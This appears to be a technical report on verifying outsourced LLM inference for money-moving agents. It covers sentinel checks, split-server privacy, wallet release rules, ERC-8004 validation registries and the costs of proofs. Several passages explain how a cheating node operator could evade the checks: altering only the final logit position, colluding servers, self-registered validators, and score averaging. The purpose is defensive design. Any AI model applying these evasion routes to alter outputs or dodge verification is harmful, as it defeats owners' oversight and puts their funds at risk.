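SIGMA, published in 2024, needed under a minute for one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) reports a protocol 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA. Each of the two servers does no more work than it would for ordinary inference, so a 2-cent answer should cost about 4 cents in server time. The client needs 179 MB of storage to use Llama 2-70B, compared with 140 GB to run it locally.

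### Privacy that also checks the model

A node that can't read a request also can't tell which parts of it are a test. Pal and colleagues use this to check the model:

1. A trusted party runs the model on many random sequences of three tokens and publishes the logits.
2. The agent picks one sequence at random and scatters its three tokens, called sentinels, through the prompt. It sets the model's attention so that the sentinels and the real prompt can't influence each other.
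3. The node processes the encrypted or split prompt and returns the logits for every position in the same protected form.
4. The agent recovers the logits and compares those of the sentinels with the published ones.
5. If they match, the agent draws its answer from the logits that follow the real prompt.

The last step suits the trading agent particularly well because the agent makes the random draw, so the operator can't keep redrawing until the answer is HOLD.

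The test separates models clearly. Pal and colleagues add up the differences between all the logits. Runs of the same model with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.91, while one extra training step produced a difference of at least 471, and using 8-bit weights produced one of at least 3,499. They recommend a limit of 15 to 20. These measurements came from ordinary GPU runs, so a network would have to repeat them with its own mix of graphics cards and its privacy method, which may introduce larger rounding errors.

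A version with added noise, run on SIGMA, is reportedly about 15 times faster than zkLLM for one pass through Llama-2-7B. That was a strong argument for this method in February 2026, but FlashProve has since achieved an even larger speedup over zkLLM, so speed alone no longer favours the method over a proof. Its advantage over FlashProve is that it also hides the prompt from the node.

The sentinels provide much weaker protection against targeted manipulation. In a 100-token prompt, a cheating node has about one chance in 177,000 of guessing all three sentinel positions. But some privacy methods reveal the order of the positions, and the trading decision depends only on the logits at the last one. A sentinel is there in 3 of 103 cases, so a node that alters only that position would pass about 97% of the time. With a simple splitting scheme, it could add 10 to its part of HOLD's logit without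 knowing the logit itself. Pal and colleagues point out that a related trick, skipping a few positions, saves almost no computation, but an operator who gains from the trade has a reason to cheat anyway.

Gupta and colleagues designed their protocol for servers that may deviate from it in any way. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The protocol is therefore better suited to large decisions, as long as the two servers don't collude.

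On a decentralised network, one person can easily register two nodes, combine both parts of the prompt and read it without leaving a trace. The agent's owner should therefore choose two companies with separate ownership and staff. Canaries are still useful, because neither server can read one alone. If somebody uses a canary that existed only in the split prompt, the two servers have probably shared their data.

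## Deciding when a checked answer may move money

A failed check is little use if the agent has already sent the money. To protect funds, the transaction has to wait until the check passes.

An agent that holds the private key to an ordinary blockchain account can spend everything in it, whether or not the agent's answer passed a check. The owner can prevent this by keeping the money in a smart-contract wallet, which carries out only the transactions its code allows. The agent can then only propose a transfer, and the contract rejects any proposal without valid evidence. Chainlink's *What Is the Verifiable AI Stack?*, a vendor's page, describes this pattern for cryptographic proofs.

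### Rules for a $2 million transfer

Suppose an agent manages $2 million in a lending pool. It makes five calls to a model, using 40,000 tokens in total, and then proposes moving everything to another pool that pays one percentage point more interest. The first four calls summarise news, read the second pool's documents, compare rates and estimate risks. The fifth writes the transfer. The wallet could apply these rules:

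```
Release the transfer only if
1. the evidence refers to the approved model and settings
2. it covers all five calls, each linked to the one before
3. it contains the hash of the fifth answer
4. the pool and amount match the fifth answer
5. the nonces are new and the evidence is under two hours old
6. the destination is on the approved list
7. the day's total stays within the limit
8. one hour has passed and nobody has cancelled
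```

Without the second rule, an operator could combine valid evidence from five different decisions. Song links the turns of a conversation by including a commitment to the previous state in each new proof. The fourth rule covers the agent's own software, which might otherwise turn a correct answer into the wrong transaction.

Krishnan and colleagues give a sample rule that allows a transfer only if every entry in the evidence log includes a hardware certificate. If the rule is taken literally, an empty log satisfies it, because the log has no entry without a certificate. A wallet therefore also needs to check that the evidence exists, which they recommend separately, and that the log has an entry for every model output, which another of their sample rules requires.

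The approved list may protect the money better than any check on the model. If the operator replaces the destination with its own address, the wallet rejects the transfer even if every other check misses the change. The operator could still send the money to the worst pool on the list, so the owner should list only pools that could safely hold the full $2 million.

A spending limit has to apply to the running total, or an attacker could split one large transfer into many small ones. At a limit of $100,000 a day, this move would take 20 days, so the owner could set a high limit for transfers between approved pools and a low one for everything else.

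The one-hour delay gives the owner time to cancel and gives slower checks time to finish. The extra interest is worth $20,000 a year, so each hour of waiting costs about $2.28.

These rules don't help if one stolen key can change them. As of October 2026, ASPERN had examined who controlled 481 vaults. Of these, 100 vaults holding a total of $1.60 billion were each controlled by a single key and had no guardian. Changes to the wallet's rules should require several people's signatures and a longer delay than transfers do.

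An owner can also enforce checks without a smart-contract wallet by having a key service hold the account's signing key and sign each approved transfer itself. The service could instead release the key only to software with an approved hardware certificate, much as OPAQUE's system does with model weights, but this is less safe. Software that has the key can sign any transaction, and an attacker who got inside the protected area, as one did at NEAR AI, could copy the key and empty the account.

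### Proofs too large to post

A contract can check a small proof directly. A Groth16 proof, which takes little gas to check, is about 200 bytes, according to Krishnan and colleagues. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB. Ethereum charges up to 40 gas per byte for transactions that consist mostly of data, so posting a FlashProve proof would take about 750 million gas, or more than twelve full blocks at the cap of 60 million gas per block. Attestable's proofs are smaller, but even the smallest would fill about three blocks.

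A committee can check the proof off-chain instead. Each member downloads it, runs the verifier and signs a hash of the proof, the request and the answer. The contract then needs only enough signatures, such as five from a committee of seven. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest, there is about a 0.02% chance that at least five are dishonest and can approve a false proof, and a 2.6% chance that at least three are dishonest and can block a valid one.

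Such a committee is easier to hold to account than one that votes on the answer itself. If a member approves an invalid proof, anyone who kept the proof can run the verifier later and show that the member was wrong to approve it.

Another solution is to prove that the verifier accepted the large proof, and post only that second, much shorter proof. *Sable* estimates that the hashing in this step would take about 6% as long as the original proof. The rest of the step hasn't been built yet, so *Sable* also needs a committee for now.

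### ERC-8004 and its registries

A wallet also needs a way to find out which validators have checked an agent's work. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, set out three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file describing the agent.
- The reputation registry helps clients publish feedback on agents.
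- The validation registry records requests for checks and the validators' answers, each a score from 0 to 100.

The validator can be a single trusted party, a committee, a service with deposits or a contract that checks proofs. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* warns that checking on-chain can easily exceed the gas limit and recommends checking batches off-chain.

In De Rossi and colleagues' draft, the contract rejects answers that arrive after a set time. Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, a later version, stores each answer and lets the validator update it, for instance from provisional to final. A wallet that reads a score from the registry too early could therefore act on a provisional one.

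Many people have registered agents, but most entries contain little useful information. ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations by October 2026, of which only 22% had a readable description. Ten addresses wrote 42% of the 735,701 ratings, and about four in five rated agents had only one rater. These figures don't include validations, so they don't show how often anyone uses the validation registry, which matters most here.

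A validation entry shows that a particular address gave a particular score to a request with a particular hash, but not that the validator checked anything. The agent's owner or operator chooses the validator, so a dishonest owner or operator can register a second address and use it to give itself a score of 100. The wallet should have its own list of accepted validators and confirm that the hash covers the transfer.

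An average score can also hide a failed check. If nine validators give 100 and one gives 0, the average is 90, and a wallet that requires 80 would release the money.

The standard leaves penalties to other systems. In the forum thread *ERC-8004*, a developer offers one called AgentChain, in which the client's payment is held in escrow while others can challenge the result. A dispute over 4 billion steps takes 11 rounds. The winner collects both sides' deposits, so the system is open to the self-challenge described earlier.

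Ethereum's draft standard *ERC 8126* would give each agent a risk score from 0 to 100, based on five types of verification. The score may help an owner choose an agent, but it doesn't show whether an operator altered a particular answer. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports two further drafts from October, one on group decisions and one on linking agents to on-chain records.

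### Checking the five calls

At the earlier price of $10 per million tokens, the five calls cost 40 cents. The table is based on an assumed 8,000 tokens per call to an open model with about 32 billion weights.

| Method | Delay | Extra cost | Who can read the prompts | Who or what the owner must trust | Catches one altered answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query testing | None | 0.3 to 4.8 cents per test | Node | The trusted copy, and the node to treat tests like real requests | No |
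| Recomputation | Under a minute | About 40 cents | Node and checker | The checker | Yes, if the results must match exactly |
| Challenge window | Seven days | $384 in lost interest | Node and challengers | At least one honest challenger | Only if somebody reruns the job in time |
| Attestation | Seconds | About 3 cents | Nobody, if the protection holds | The chip maker, the software and anyone with access to the machine | Yes, if the protection holds |
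| Full *Sable* proof | About 18 minutes | About 65 cents | Node, prover and committee | The verifier program and the committee | Yes |

FlashProve's 1,024-token limit rules it out, because each call is nearly eight times as long. Cutting the text into 40 pieces wouldn't help, because the model would read each piece without the others, and the proofs would cover 40 different requests. FlashProve's apparent speed advantage also depends on batches of 24. At the batched speed Pogorelec reports for one H100, 40,000 tokens would take six minutes, compared with 38 minutes at the single-request speed.

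*Sable* can handle calls of this length. At its measured speeds, proving the five calls takes about 16 minutes on one GPU, and checking the proofs takes another two or three. Five GPUs could make the proofs in just over three minutes for the same total GPU cost. Attestable's system would need less than 13 minutes on one GPU at its reported speed, but noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Attestable hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't yet judge how secure it is.

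Exact recomputation is the best single choice for an owner with a suitable GPU. It catches an altered answer within a minute, costs 40 cents, and doesn't reveal the plan to another company. A full proof is more useful when the $2 million belongs to many depositors who don't trust the owner's machine. If the plan must also stay secret from the node operator, the first run should be on an attested node.

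If the model's weights are closed, the owner can't recompute the answers or use *Sable*. The best option is probably to run the calls on attested machines at two unrelated companies, and to require a longer delay and a person's approval before the transfer.

### Five chances for a false alarm

A check with a low error rate can still cause frequent problems when a decision depends on several calls. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five calls is

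```
1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9%
```

An agent that makes 69 calls per decision would get a false alarm half the time.

The extra checks don't make a manipulator's task harder in the same way. An operator who wants to redirect the transfer can leave the first four answers alone and change only the fifth. If a check misses 5% of altered answers, the operator succeeds 5% of the time, however many honest answers came before. An operator who can choose which call to attack will target the one with the weakest check. If four checks miss 1% of alterations and the other misses 20%, the operator succeeds 20% of the time.

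Repeating a failed check reduces false alarms. If the wallet accepts an answer that passes on either of two independent attempts, an honest answer fails 0.01% of the time, and the chance of at least one failure in five calls is about 0.05%. But the manipulator also gets a second attempt, which raises its success rate from 5% to 9.75%. For a $2 million transfer, a check that almost never rejects honest work, such as an exact comparison, is better than repeating an unreliable one.

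### Why a $20 payment is different

If the agent makes the same five calls before paying $20 for market data, the *Sable* proof still costs 65 cents. Even if it catches every altered answer, it saves money only if operators would otherwise steal more than 3.25% of such payments. For the $2 million transfer, one theft in about 3 million decisions would justify that cost.

Attestation is easier to justify. It adds 3 cents per payment, so it covers its cost if it prevents one theft in about 600 payments. Recomputing one payment in 20 adds an average of 2 cents per payment. If these audits recognise 95% of altered answers, the earlier formula gives a deposit of $421 to deter a $20 theft. Deterring a $2 million theft with the same audits would take a deposit of about $42 million.

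A sensible setup for small payments therefore combines an attested node, occasional recomputation and a daily limit of perhaps $100. The data seller won't wait seven days for $20, and may not wait 18 minutes. The operator's deposit still has to cover all the agents the operator serves, because altering 1,000 of these $20 payments at once would bring in $20,000.

Krishnan and colleagues choose checks by the type of action. They require no proof of the model's work when an agent reads or updates data, a hardware certificate for financial decisions, and both a certificate and a cryptographic proof for the most critical ones. The $20 payment and the $2 million transfer are both financial decisions, so the checks a wallet requires should also depend on the amount.

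Virani uses stronger checks for answers with higher risk scores. The score is a weighted sum of the money at stake, the opportunities for attack and the sensitivity of the data. For the small model BERT-Base, Virani calculates that this approach cuts the average gas cost by 61% compared with proving every answer, although several of the paper's numbers are projections.

A weighted sum can underrate a large transfer. If the three factors have equal weights, a transfer that scores the maximum for amount at stake and zero on the other two gets only a third of the maximum total. The wallet should therefore set a minimum check for each range of amounts, whatever the total score.

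### Combining methods

Two checks are better than one if an attacker has to defeat them separately. Suppose each misses 5% of altered answers. If their failures are independent, only 0.25% of altered answers get past both. If four of those five percentage points come from a weakness they share, about 4% get past both, so the second check adds very little.

Attestation and recomputation on the owner's machine complement each other. An attacker who breaks into the protected area can sign a false answer, but the owner's GPU will produce a different one. Attestation also hides the prompt from the node's operator, which recomputation can't do. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise includes repeated computation on several kinds of trusted system.

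Other combinations add much less than they seem to:

- Two TEEs of the same type in one operator's home, because the same physical attack works on both.
- Three checking nodes that belong to one company.
- Seven committee members who all run the same verifier program, if the risk is a bug in that program.
- A node's signed receipt and its own log, because the operator can falsify both.
- Any number of model checks that all start from the same manipulated price.

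Requiring two checks to pass also increases false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 1% of honest calls and the errors are independent, a five-call decision from an honest operator fails 9.6% of the time. The second check should therefore cover a risk that the first one leaves open.

In Krishnan and colleagues' format, a certificate can arrive immediately and a cryptographic proof can follow later. This can speed up work the agent can undo. For the $2 million transfer, the wallet has to wait for both, because if the proof failed after the money had moved, the owner would learn what went wrong too late to stop it. *Sable*'s 18 minutes fit within the one-hour delay.

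### When a check fails or no evidence arrives

The wallet should leave the money where it is by default. In this example, waiting costs about $55 a day in lost interest, so a false alarm costs little. Confiscating the operator's deposit needs stronger evidence than pausing a transfer.

The agent can then retry at a node with a different owner, using the original nonce. If only the third call failed, the first two answers are still usable. The agent has to repeat the fourth and fifth calls only if the new third answer is different, because their prompts depend on it. The agent's owner should set a retry limit in advance and arrange for a person to be alerted when the agent reaches it.

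An operator may blame missing evidence on a value outside *Sable*'s permitted range, but no such value occurred in tests on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or on 160 sequences designed to cause trouble. With an open model, the owner can run the same request and check whether it produces an out-of-range value.

Leaving the money where it is can be dangerous if the current lending pool is failing. An operator who wants to keep the money there can withhold evidence for every withdrawal, so the wallet needs an emergency withdrawal that doesn't depend on the model. For example, the owner or a simple program that watches the pool's reserves could withdraw everything to one address fixed in advance. Someone who triggers this withdrawal falsely costs the owner some interest but can't take the money.

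The owner should keep the prompts, answers, receipts, evidence and verifier version for every failed attempt, and the reason it failed. ERC-8004 can store a hash of this record on the blockchain, where nobody can delete it, but somebody still has to keep the files. The owner should encrypt them, because they reveal the agent's plans, and leave out any signing keys. The owner needs to keep the files at least until the deadline for claiming the operator's deposit.
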